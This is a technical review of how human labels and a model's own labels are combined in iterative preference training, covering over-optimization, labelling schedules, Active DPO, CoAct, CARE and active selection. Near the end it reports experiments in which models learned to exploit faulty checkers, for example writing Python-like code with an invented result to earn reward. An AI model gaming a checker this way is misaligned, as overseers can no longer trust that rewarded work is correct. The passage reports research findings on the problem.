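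Relying only on recent data also caused a problem. Meta trained the early versions on the best responses from the previous version alone, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding top responses from all the earlier versions fixed this. For the next generation, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new human labels. The reward model trained on every label collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches. A plausible reason is that a reward model can still learn something about what people like from an old comparison, whereas DPO would use it to adjust the probability of outdated responses.

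*Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang et al., 2024) compared labels on a model's own outputs with labels on existing data. The model was Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and GPT supplied the labels. In one version, GPT scored about 3,000 human-written responses from the model's initial training data. In the other, it scored 1,700 responses that the model had just written. Each set of scores was used to train a separate evaluator, which then graded a much larger number of the model's responses to make preference pairs for DPO. The table gives the resulting change in percentage points on three tests, with the 1,700 responses drawn at random.

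| Test | Labels on existing data | Labels on the model's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | +0.84 | +1.18 |
| MMLU, with five worked examples | +0.02 | +1.00 |
| MMLU, without examples | +0.66 | +0.10 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Results on most of these measures varied by about half a point or more between runs, so only the middle row shows a clear difference. Choosing the responses for variety instead of at random raised all three figures in the right-hand column by less than half a point each.

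The comparison also confounds how fresh the labels are with how many there are. Most of the human-written responses got high scores, so Chen and colleagues kept only 200, with an equal number at each score, to train the evaluator. They made a fairer comparison on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with 200 training examples on each side. When the model answered without writing out its reasoning, labels on existing data lowered its score by 5.7 points, and labels on its own outputs raised it by 1.3. When it did write out its reasoning, the two scores were within half a point. The experiment shows that fresh labels can make a better evaluator, but it covered only one round of training, so it doesn't show that they limit drift over time.

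### Over-optimization over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied the process over four rounds. In each round, the current language model answered 1,000 prompts, an oracle compared its answers, a new reward model was trained on the comparisons, and the language model was trained against that reward model. The oracle, which stood in for people, was a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters. The new reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the language model had 410 million.

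They measured how far the language model had moved from its original version by KL divergence, the average log of the ratio of new to old probability for responses the new model writes. A divergence of 200 means that, in a 200-token response, the new model typically makes each token about 2.7 times as likely as the original did. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence if the language model restarted from its original version in each round.

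This held even when each reward model trained only on the newest labels. Those reward models had no more data than the first one, so the improvement must have come from labelling more relevant outputs. Pooling the labels from all rounds gave the best results, especially at divergences between 50 and 200. When Wolf and colleagues sampled from the pool to keep the training set at its original size, the results were only slightly better than with the newest labels alone. Most of the advantage of pooling therefore came from having more data.

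The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth in every design. The starting point for each round mattered a great deal. When the language model continued from its previous version instead of restarting, it over-optimized again in the second round, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. By then its outputs had also lost much of their variety. Starting from a mixture of the old and new versions worked better, but the most over-optimized runs still did not recover.

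Self-training normally continues from the previous version of the model, so if people are brought in late, their labels can be accurate and still fail to repair it. Iterative DPO can also carry errors forward through its reference model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that each round usually uses the last round's model as the reference. If wrong labels have distorted that model, the penalty for moving away from the reference keeps the next model close to the distorted one.

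### Asking users during a conversation

A deployed chatbot can collect labels on its current outputs from its users. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot that did this. After each message from the user, a classifier estimated how satisfied the user was with the chatbot's last reply, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was below 0.5, the chatbot apologized, asked what it should have said, and used the answer as a training example. If the estimate was above 0.5, the user's message became an example of how to continue a conversation.

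The users were crowdworkers making small talk, and the chatbot chose its replies from a fixed list. Hancock and colleagues tested how often the chatbot could pick from 20 candidates the reply that a human had given. The table shows the results when the chatbot started from 20,000 examples of conversation between humans.

| Examples added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.3% |
| 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4% |
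| 60,000 answers to the chatbot's question | 37.8% |
| Both | 39.7% |
| 32,000 of the chatbot's own replies, with high predicted satisfaction | 22.7% |
| 33,000 of the chatbot's own replies, unfiltered | 19.3% |

Training the chatbot on its own replies made it worse, even when the classifier had approved them, but training it on human corrections made it better. When the chatbot started with 131,000 human conversation examples, adding both kinds of user message raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

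The trigger depended on the user's reaction instead of the chatbot's confidence. Hancock and colleagues compared the two on replies that users had rated. Flagging replies when the chatbot was least confident caught 99% of the bad ones, but 61% of the flagged replies were fine. The satisfaction classifier, trained on only 1,000 ratings, caught 84% of the bad replies, and 84% of the replies it flagged were bad. It can also catch confident errors, which selection by uncertainty tends to miss, but only if the user notices them. A user who asks for the original price of a coat and gets a plausible wrong answer has no reason to complain.

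Users' dissatisfaction may be harder to detect now that chatbots rarely reply with nonsense. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (2026) tested how well a program could detect it from the user's next message, checking the program's guesses against users' own reports. The program succeeded only to some extent. Useful clues included changes in how a user behaved or wrote.

Recent methods mostly skip the question and learn from complaints that users make unprompted. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model rereads its own response with the user's follow-up message in view. For each token of the response, the training signal is

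$$\log \frac{p_{\text{with}}}{p_{\text{without}}}$$

where $p_{\text{with}}$ is the probability that the model gives the token when it can see the follow-up, and $p_{\text{without}}$ is the probability when it can't. If the user complains that they wanted only a yes or a no, the tokens of a long explanation become less likely in hindsight, and training discourages them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also trains on users' follow-up messages, and reports improvements over strong baselines. However, it used a fixed set of past conversations. Its expectation of larger gains from a model that keeps learning while in use remains untested there.

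Researchers disagree about how useful such feedback is. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found it to be a noisy training signal. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute much of that finding to the language models that judge the results. They had models revise faulty responses from real conversations. A large model fixed the problem 89% of the time when given the user's complaint and 70% of the time without it. A small model's rates were 53% and 26%.

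In cases where only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, a language model judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. The same judge had decided which revisions fixed the problem, though, and its decisions on these real conversations agreed only weakly with human annotators' decisions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had to discard about half of the complaints because they reflected one user's wishes, such as wanting a vegan recipe, and would not apply to everyone who asked the same question.

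### How often to ask

The coat question from earlier shows roughly how much delay can reduce the chance of sampling a correct solution. Three training updates on the wrong majority raised the share of wrong solutions from 62.5% to 97%. Before the first update, a fresh set of eight solutions has a 98% chance of including at least one correct answer. After one, two and three updates, the chance falls to 80%, 46% and 21%. If a human label arrives after the third update, the set will usually contain no correct solution for it to reinforce.

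*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared several schedules for collecting labels on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. A larger reward model trained on real human feedback simulated the human choices. The offline schedule collected all its labels on the original model's responses. The periodic schedule switched to a newly trained model after every 25,600 labels, and the online schedule updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels. The periodic and online schedules did much better than the offline one for the same number of labels. The best version was online and also chose pairs by the reward model's uncertainty. Together, these two changes let it match the result of 200,000 offline labels with fewer than 20,000, a tenfold reduction. The paper extrapolates that the reduction would be a thousandfold at a million labels.

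Shorter periods bring larger gains but require more computing, because the periodic schedule trains new models from scratch each time. With 200,000 labels, a period of 25,600 requires about eight rounds of training, and a period of 64 would require 3,125. The online schedule avoids this by slightly adjusting the existing models after each batch.

In earlier online methods, performance collapsed after a number of batches despite frequent new labels. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which pushes the model slightly towards both responses in a pair.

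With very few labels, it may hardly matter when they are collected. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO on predicting the structure of a protein, a task that involves no human preferences. With 100 labels, the difference was negligible. With 1,000, the online version reached an average structural accuracy score of 0.71 out of 1, while the offline version stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. This is probably because 100 labels don't change the model enough to make its outputs much different.

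Some schedules fall between the two extremes. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes "semi-online" DPO, which replaces the model that writes the responses with the current version every $s$ training steps. Setting $s = 1$ makes the process fully online. *CoRe* (2026), a system that rewrites search queries on a video platform and retrains every week, uses a similar schedule. Its developers' experience fits the finding that such schedules close most of the gap to fully on-policy training. An automatic relevance model supplies CoRe's rewards, so new labels are available whenever the developers want them. Human labels take longer to collect, so training must either pause until they arrive or continue without them.

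Even the small delay in the self-feeding chatbot measurably reduced its accuracy. Hancock and colleagues compared collecting 40,000 corrections in one go with retraining the chatbot after the first 20,000. Retraining halfway raised accuracy from 36.7% to 37.1%, a small but statistically significant gain. The same test with messages from satisfied users showed no benefit, probably because those messages had little to do with the chatbot's current mistakes.

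Labels don't have to be collected at a constant rate. Christiano and colleagues asked for many at the start, so that the agent would not learn bad habits from an untrained reward model. They then made the rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so the period between one and two million steps gets as many labels as the period between two and four million. Human contractors followed this schedule only approximately. On most of the video games, their labels worked about as well as the same number of labels from the program or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer of the program's labels. This is possibly because the contractors worked in bursts, which left many labels on similar moments of play and few on the rest.

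## How human labels and self-made labels are combined

Human labels cover only part of each training round, so developers have to decide what to do with the examples that nobody checked. They can train on the model's own labels for those examples, give those labels less weight, or leave the examples out.

One simple design uses human labels only at the start. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs*, trained a reward model on 15% of the labels in existing preference datasets and had it label the rest. They then retrained it on the labels it was confident about, and stopped once too few confident labels remained. With no new human labels, the model's confidence was the only safeguard against its own mistakes. The reward model improved by 7.88% on average and came close to one trained on every label, but Huang and colleagues noted that later rounds on similar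 data helped less and could make it worse.

Active DPO, CoAct and CARE continue to collect labels during training. In their experiments, the labels came from an existing dataset, GPT-5 or an answer key, so no person provided labels while a model was training.

### Active DPO

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, adapted DPO so that it asks only about uncertain pairs. Their method works through a fixed collection of prompts, each with two ready-made responses:

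1. The program takes a batch of pairs and computes each pair's margin in implicit reward.
2. If the margin is below 1.5, the program looks up the oracle's label.
3. If the margin is 1.5 or more, the response with the higher implicit reward becomes the winner without any check.
4. The model takes one DPO training step on the whole batch and moves on to the next.

The paper's formula swaps steps 2 and 3, but its text and query counts match this order. A margin of 1.5 means the model implicitly gives one response an 82% chance of being preferred. Every margin is zero before training, so the oracle labels all of the first batches. The model labels more pairs itself as its margins grow.

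A self-made label always agrees with the model's current ranking, so it can't correct a mistake in that ranking. DPO limits the harm somewhat, because a self-made label at a margin of 1.5 has a weight of only 0.18 in training. But each training step on such a label still widens the margin, even on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

Ji and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 62,000 pairs. They describe the labels as human, but the dataset appears to be the one used to train the chatbot Zephyr, and that dataset's labels came from GPT-4's ratings. The table gives the average score on six benchmarks and the individual scores on two of them, TruthfulQA and GSM8K. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems.

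| Training | Labels bought | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
| DPO on every label | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 30.2 |
| Active DPO without self-made labels | 43,000 | 58.5 | 41.8 | 28.8 |
| Active DPO | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| Active DPO, threshold of 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 |

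Active DPO got the best average with about half the labels, but its whole advantage came from TruthfulQA. On the other five benchmarks, it averaged 61.7, compared with 62.0 for DPO with every label. Choosing the uncertain pairs did not help by itself, since Active DPO without self-made labels scored no higher than ordinary DPO that had stopped early, after fewer labels.

The self-made labels therefore accounted for the difference in results, which was not always an improvement. With a threshold of 1.0, the model labelled about three quarters of the pairs itself. Its TruthfulQA score rose further, but its mathematics score fell well below that of the model before preference training. Ji and colleagues suggest overfitting and unstable training as reasons for the weaker results.

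They also proved a guarantee for a simplified version, in which the reward is a linear function of $d$ features and the best response beats every other by at least $\Delta$. The number of queries then grows roughly as $d^2/\Delta^2$, regardless of how many rounds the program runs. But the simplified version skips confident pairs instead of labelling them, so the proof doesn't cover the self-made labels. The experiment doesn't test drift over rounds either, because the model trained once on responses written in advance.

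### CoAct

CoAct, the method of Xu and colleagues, uses responses that the current model has just written. On the mathematics datasets, each of its four rounds goes like this:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each of 1,675 questions.
2. For each question, the program pairs a solution that has the most common answer with one that has the rarest, and labels the common one the winner.
3. The oracle receives 300 pairs, half from the questions with the least agreement and half from high-agreement questions unlike any it has verified.
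4. The oracle confirms or reverses each label.
5. The model writes new questions, using as examples the high-agreement questions on which the oracle confirmed its label. It solves and labels them in the same way, and the program keeps those with enough agreement.
6. The model trains on the 300 oracle-labelled pairs, the unchecked pairs with high agreement and the pairs from the new questions. The program discards the remaining low-agreement pairs.

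The training loss is DPO plus a term that directly raises the probability of the winning solution. The oracle was GPT-5 with access to the reference solutions. When both solutions in a pair were wrong, it picked the one with the better reasoning, so an oracle-labelled winner can still have the wrong answer.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, each round contained 865 to 1,065 training pairs, of which 565 to 765 had labels that nobody had checked. GPT-5 agreed with 80% to 83% of the labels that the Llama model made by voting.

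Over the four rounds, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.5% to 43.6%. It reached 34.6% when the 300 pairs were chosen at random. It reached 39.4% with the best alternative rule, which selected the 600 questions with the highest entropy and then, from those, the 300 with the smallest margins for labeling.

The benefit depended on how good the model already was. On competition mathematics, Llama started at 4.6% accuracy. After one round, it reached 8.5% with CoAct and 11.4% with random queries, and CoAct took the lead only in the third round. Xu and colleagues attribute this slow start to noise in the early self-made labels. A Qwen3 model that already solved 88.4% of the GSM8K problems ended between 93.6% and 94.8% under every rule. On competition mathematics, however, the same model reached 75.7% with CoAct and 70.9% with random queries.

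### Selection or extra data

CoAct differs from the competing methods both in how it selects pairs and in how many it trains on. The competing methods appear to have trained only on their 300 oracle-labelled pairs per round, about a third as many as CoAct used. Xu and colleagues also ran CoAct without its self-made labels, without its new questions, and without either. The table shows the Llama model's accuracy after four rounds.

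| Training | GSM8K | Competition mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random queries | 34.6% | 12.1% | 9.6% |
| Best rival rule | 39.4% | 13.1% | 14.9% |
| CoAct's queries alone | 36.4% | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| CoAct's queries and new questions | 39.9% | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| CoAct's queries and self-made labels | 41.2% | 12.1% | 15.2% |
| All of CoAct | 43.6% | 14.5% | 16.0% |

CoAct beats random queries by 9.0 points on GSM8K. Its queries alone account for 1.8 of those points, and the extra data adds the other 7.2. On competition mathematics, its queries alone did no better than random ones. They helped more in physics, but that test has only 156 questions, so each is worth 0.6 points. On all three tests, the best rival rule for choosing queries did better than CoAct's queries alone. If the extra data also added 7.2 points to that rule's GSM8K score, the rule would reach about 47% and beat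 CoAct.

But this comparison is unfair to CoAct's selection, which also filters out wrong self-made labels. With 82.6% of its selections wrong in the fourth round on GSM8K, the 150 queries on high-agreement questions kept about 124 wrong examples out of the unchecked set. This benefit disappears when there are no self-made labels to filter. The corrected pairs may also be poor training material, since the model often had no correct solution to put in them. To separate the effect of selection from that of extra data, researchers would need to test random queries and the best rival rule with the same self-made labels and new questions.

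The new questions also act as a filter, because the model bases them on questions it has solved. It should therefore be able to solve most of them and label them more accurately. On competition mathematics, where most of the original questions were too hard, self-made labels on the original questions added 0.2 points, while the new questions added 1.4.

A higher agreement threshold improves the quality of self-made labels but reduces their number. Xu and colleagues got the best results when they required four or five of the eight solutions to agree. A lower threshold let in too many wrong labels, and a higher one left too few pairs to train on.

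### CARE

Wang and colleagues built a stricter filter into their method, CARE, which trains with GRPO rewards instead of preference pairs. At every training step, the model writes eight solutions to each of 64 questions. A small neural network predicts how likely the majority answer to each question is to be right, and the program sorts the questions into three groups.

- It trusts the 16 questions with the highest predictions and keeps their votes as labels.
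- Of the other 48, it sends 13 to the oracle, choosing those where it expects a true label to change the training signal most.
- It drops the remaining 35.

These numbers are for a 20% labelling budget and the two larger Qwen3 models. For the smallest model, whose reliability predictions were less accurate, Wang and colleagues trusted the model's votes on only 10% of the questions and dropped 70%. On a set of logic puzzles, they trusted none of that model's votes.

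CARE also gives the trusted votes less influence than purchased labels. If the predicted chance that a vote is right is $c$, every advantage computed from that vote shrinks to

$$A^{\text{mix}} = c\,\tilde{A}$$

where $\tilde{A}$ is the advantage from the majority vote. Questions with a purchased label keep their full advantages. Suppose the program trusts the vote for 144 in the coat question, with $c = 0.8$. Each wrong solution then gets an advantage of +0.62 instead of +0.77, so training still reinforces the mistake, only more slowly.

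A weight of $c$ is too high for questions like this one. If the vote is right with probability 0.8, and a wrong vote would mean that all the other solutions are correct, the average of the true advantages is $(0.8 - 0.2)\tilde{A} = 0.6\tilde{A}$. A weight of 0.8 is right only if a wrong vote would mean that no solution is correct, since the true advantages are then zero.

After a short warm-up period, the oracle labels only questions whose votes the reliability network rates as unreliable, and the network learns only from the oracle's labels. If the network wrongly rates the votes on a certain kind of problem as reliable, it gets no new labels on those problems that could reveal the error. CoAct avoids this by using half its budget on questions where the model's answers mostly agree.

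### When unchecked votes do harm

Wang and colleagues compared CARE with other ways of using a 20% label budget on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The requested labels came from the dataset's answer key. In the other methods, every problem without a requested label kept its majority-vote label. The table gives average accuracy on six test sets for three Qwen3 models.

| Labels bought | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
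|---|---|---|---|
| None, votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20%, at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, by highest entropy | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| 20%, by exact effect on training | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Querying humans for 20% of the labels, chosen by entropy, gave slightly worse results than using no human labels for two of the models and only slightly better results for the third. The scores probably understate the problem, because Wang and colleagues aimed to score the best version from each run, and most of the runs with unfiltered votes later collapsed. On the logic puzzles, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 26.3% with votes alone, 12.8% with entropy queries and 85.3% with CARE.

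The method in the fourth row used effects computed exactly from the answer key. CARE could only estimate these effects, so it had less information for choosing which questions humans should label. Because it still did better for all three models, its advantage must come largely from how it handled the questions humans didn't label.

Wang and colleagues then removed all the unchecked votes from the rival methods and trained on the human labels alone. Every rival method improved, so the wrong votes had cancelled much of the benefit of the human labels. Removing the trusted but unchecked votes from CARE made it worse, so some unchecked votes were worth keeping.

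A further test used the answer key to reduce the influence of every wrong vote to almost zero while keeping the right votes. For most models, this worked about as well as having every label. A perfect filter would therefore remove most of the need for more labels, at least on tasks where the model's votes are often right.

CARE also matched full labelling on the smallest model when the budget rose to 40%. However, a comparison with other filters is still missing. Wang and colleagues used the random-query run to represent methods that start from a fixed set of labelled examples, but that run left out the filters those methods use.

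### The mixed-label theorem

The harm from unchecked votes seems to contradict a theorem of Xu and colleagues, according to which noisy labels should help as long as fewer than half are wrong. Suppose a developer has $N_o$ correct labels from the oracle and $N_{ai}$ self-made labels, each wrong with probability $e$. Let the gap be how far a trained model falls short of the best possible one. The theorem compares $g_o$, the gap after training on oracle labels alone, with $g_m$, the gap after training on both kinds:

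$$\frac{g_o}{g_m} \ge \sqrt{1 + (1-2e)^2\,\frac{N_{ai}}{N_o}}$$

If 20% of 3,000 self-made labels are wrong, $(1-2e)^2$ is 0.36, and the 3,000 labels count as 1,080 correct ones. With 300 oracle labels, the ratio is then at least $\sqrt{1 + 1080/300} = \sqrt{4.6}$, or about 2.1, so the mixture would cut the gap by more than half. With 600 self-made labels, closer to the number CoAct used in a round, the ratio is at least 1.3.

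The proof measures how much each label reveals about the right parameters for the model. If a person would prefer response A with probability $\mu$, random errors change the probability of a label in A's favour to

$$\tilde{\mu} = (1-2e)\mu + e$$

With $\mu = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, $\tilde{\mu}$ is 0.74, so the label says less about which response people prefer. Its information, as a fraction of a correct label's, is

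$$(1-2e)^2\,\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tilde{\mu}(1-\tilde{\mu})}$$

The fraction is 0.36 when people are evenly divided, but only 0.17 when 90% of them prefer A. Xu and colleagues prove that $(1-2e)^2$ is an upper bound on the fraction, but then use it as a lower bound. For pairs where 90% of people agree, the factor of 2.1 would fall to about 1.6.

The proof makes a second mistake at the end, where it finds an upper limit for each of the two gaps and divides one limit by the other. This doesn't give a minimum for the ratio of the gaps. If one gap is at most 10 and the other at most 5, the real gaps could be 3 and 4, and the mixture would then be worse. The argument also assumes a training method that allows for the error rate, while ordinary DPO treats every label as correct.

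The formula therefore does not give a guaranteed minimum. The underlying idea holds for random errors: if a method allows for the error rate, more labels can only add information. Even if 40% of the unchecked votes in the 20%-budget experiment were wrong, the formula would predict a small improvement from keeping them, by a factor of 1.08, but in the experiment removing them helped. Neither flaw in the proof explains this opposite result. The more important problem is the assumption that errors are random.

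### Random and systematic errors

The factor $1-2e$ also appears in a theory of reinforcement learning by Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*. They consider a single question and let $p$ be the probability that the model's solution is wrong. If a checker makes random errors, GRPO changes $p$ at the rate

$$\dot{p} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $J$ is 1 minus the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts, minus the share of correct ones that it rejects. If both shares are $e$, then $J = 1-2e$.

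When $J$ is positive, wrong solutions become rarer, and errors only slow this down. When $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing, and when it is negative, wrong solutions take over. Rad and colleagues found the same turning point when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks and added artificial errors to the rewards.

$J$ is the same for every question when errors are random, but it varies between questions with majority votes. In the coat example, the vote accepts every wrong solution and rejects every correct one, so $J$ is −1. If the vote had picked the correct answer, $J$ would be +1.

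Suppose 1,000 questions have an average $J$ of 0.6 and 20% of the rewards are wrong. If the errors are random and equally common on every question, the model improves on all 1,000, but more slowly. If instead the vote is right on 800 questions and wrong on the other 200 in the same way as on the coat question, the model improves at full speed on the 800 and gets worse on the 200. More training solves the problem in the first case, but in the second it makes the 200 mistakes permanent. Those mistakes can also spread to similar questions, an effect this theory leaves out because it treats each question separately.

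*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error by training small models on sums of decimal numbers, with specific faults built into a correct checker. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format.

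A checker that wrongly accepted answers was more dangerous when the model could learn to trigger its errors. One faulty checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to begin with that word and still reasoned mostly correctly, but it stopped improving too early. Another checker accepted any response containing "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy could collapse this way even when the checker made very few errors at the start, so the initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome.

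Majority voting has this second kind of fault. It rewards every solution that ends in the model's most common answer, so the model can always earn the reward by repeating that answer.

Wrong majority votes do less damage while the model's wrong answers are scattered. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a run in which only 37% of the majority votes were right at the start, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Most wrong solutions did not match the wrong majority, so they correctly received no reward. This protection fades as the model's answers become more alike. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps.

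Some of the harm remains even when the wrong labels are set in advance and don't change with the model. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers replaced correct answers in the training data with the model's own wrong ones. Replacing 10% of them lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8. A formula that had corrected for random errors failed on these labels, even when given the true error rate, and only checking the labels again helped.

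### What a filter has to achieve

A filter for self-made labels has to find the questions the model gets wrong, not just lower the average error rate. If it removes scattered mistakes but keeps consistent ones, the remaining labels look more accurate, but the most harmful errors stay in. A threshold on agreement can do this, because a confident error passes any threshold.

Human labels can also help decide which self-made labels to trust on other questions. *GeoMin* (2026) uses labelled questions to learn how the model's internal states differ between right and wrong answers. It then uses those differences to score the voted answers to unlabelled questions, and keeps only those that score high enough. *TraPO* (2025) tracks how the model's success rate on each question changes during training, and trusts the self-made labels for unlabelled questions whose history resembles that of labelled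 ones. Both methods use more information than the size of the vote, but they depend on the labelled questions being similar to the unlabelled ones.

An outside check can also filter self-made labels. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that accepted a majority answer only if a program could verify a formal proof of it. For one model, this gave an average score of 35.4% on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.6% using the answer key. No such proof is available for essays and advice.

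When the check is unreliable, reducing a label's influence can work better than deleting it. In another study from the survey, only 25% to 39% of the solutions that a verifier approved were correct. Giving approved solutions more weight in the vote still improved on plain voting in all 15 comparisons, but discarding the unapproved solutions made the results worse. This is probably because unapproved solutions can still win a weighted vote when the verifier is wrong. CARE's weights don't allow this, since they reduce the influence of a vote without changing which answer wins.

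Finally, people have to check the labels that the filter accepts. If a developer draws 59 of them at random and people find no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the accepted labels are wrong. That would use about a fifth of CoAct's budget of 300 human labels per round. But 5% of 600 accepted labels is 30, and if all 30 are discount problems like the coat question, the model will keep learning the same mistake. The developer would therefore need a separate sample for each kind of question, and 59 labels for each of five kinds would use almost the whole budget.

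## Whether choosing the questions beats asking at random

Asking people to label random examples already gives a self-training model information from outside its training loop, and choosing at random takes almost no computing. Active selection is worth using only if it improves the model more than random selection does with the same number of labels. Researchers who compared the two using equal numbers of labels found conflicting results.

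### Fresh labels and chosen labels

If a method collects labels on the model's latest responses and also chooses which of them to label, either feature could explain its success. Asghari and colleagues ran versions that separate the two effects. In their online version, a Gemma model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the program picked two at random to send for comparison. Another version sent the two whose comparison produced the most disagreement in an ensemble of 100 small networks.

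Fresh labels on random pairs already brought a large gain, and choosing the pairs increased it. The tenfold saving came from both together, so it overstates the benefit of choosing alone.

One of their prompts, which asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, shows how choosing can help. The two responses with the least disagreement were "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a label on that pair would teach the model almost nothing. The two with the most disagreement were "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in substance.

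The reward model used in place of people also determined the final win rates. The results therefore show how well training met that model's criteria, without a separate check on accuracy.

### Choosing labels for a reward model

In an early test with human labels, none of three methods for choosing questions did significantly better than random choice. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used recorded human judgements of pairs of summaries. Their program repeatedly drew 16 pairs at random, used one of the methods to pick a pair and looked up its label, until it had 4,096 labels. The methods picked pairs by how close the prediction was to 50%, by the variance of an ensemble's predictions, or by Thompson sampling, which follows the predictions of one randomly chosen ensemble member.

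To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could measure each ensemble's error on each pair. The disagreement among an ensemble's members correlated only weakly with its error, at 0.36 at best, even with 42 members. They suspect that the members were too alike because all of them started from the same pretrained model. The task also left little room for improvement. Even when trained on all 92,858 labels, a reward model of the size they used (417 million parameters) agreed with people on only 62% of test pairs.

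Melo and colleagues used the same human judgements and did find a benefit, by adding variety to the selection rule. Their method needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to predict preferences about summaries of Reddit posts equally well, and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training pool.

Choosing by expected information gain without the variety term did no better than choosing at random on the Reddit posts, even when Melo and colleagues used language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters. The pool held about 93,000 pairs but only about 14,000 different prompts, and roughly 30% of the prompts in a typical batch chosen by information gain were repeats. Melo and colleagues think repeats also explain Gleave and Irving's earlier failure. But Gleave and Irving chose each item to label from 16 random candidates, which limits repetition, so their weak uncertainty estimates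 are probably the larger cause. Variety may also help less in a pool where every prompt is different.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combined variety and uncertainty in one formula. They borrowed D-optimal design from classical statistics, which picks the batch $C$ that maximizes

$$\det\left(\sum_{i \in C} p_i(1-p_i)\,d_i d_i^{\top}\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response in pair $i$ wins, and $d_i$ is the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two responses. The determinant is large only if the batch covers every direction in which responses can differ.

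Suppose there are two such directions and the budget allows two labels. Two candidate pairs differ only in the first direction, and the model gives each a probability of 50%. A third pair differs only in the second direction, and the model gives it 90%. The two most uncertain pairs score 0 because labeling them gives no information about the second direction. One of them plus the third pair scores $0.25 \times 0.09 = 0.0225$, so the rule selects that combination even though the third pair is less uncertain.

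Shen and colleagues compared eight selection methods, which appear to include random choice, using responses from three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models supplied the labels. Two versions of D-optimal design did best at ranking responses and at picking the best of 500. Training was less stable with the other methods, including choosing pairs with a predicted preference closest to 50% and choosing pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. D-optimal design worked better with small batches of labels and frequent retraining, but batch size made no clear difference to the other methods.

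In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained reward models to judge each step of a mathematical solution, and they chose training data to target confident errors. A small model rated 1,000 solutions to each problem by how convincing they looked. Of the solutions chosen for labelling, 80% were the most convincing ones with a wrong final answer, and 20% were the most convincing of the rest. A larger reward model, itself trained on human labels, labelled them. Comparing the slopes of fitted trend lines, Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing solutions uniformly at random.

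This rule needs an answer key to identify the wrong final answers. A developer with an answer key could correct a self-training model's majority votes without any selection, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where nobody knows the answers. Lightman and colleagues also tried retraining the selector as labels came in, but the process was unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting reward models were no better. Such updates are hard to avoid in self-training because the model's mistakes change from round to round.

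Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard designs waste labels on pairs whose winner is already clear. Their rule asks about the pair with the highest value of

$$D - |\hat{r}_1 - \hat{r}_2|$$

where $\hat{r}_1 - \hat{r}_2$ is the estimated difference in reward and $D$ is the margin of error around it. A difference of $3 \pm 2$ scores −1, since the first response wins anywhere in that range. A difference of $0.2 \pm 0.5$ scores 0.3, so the program asks about that pair even though its margin of error is smaller.

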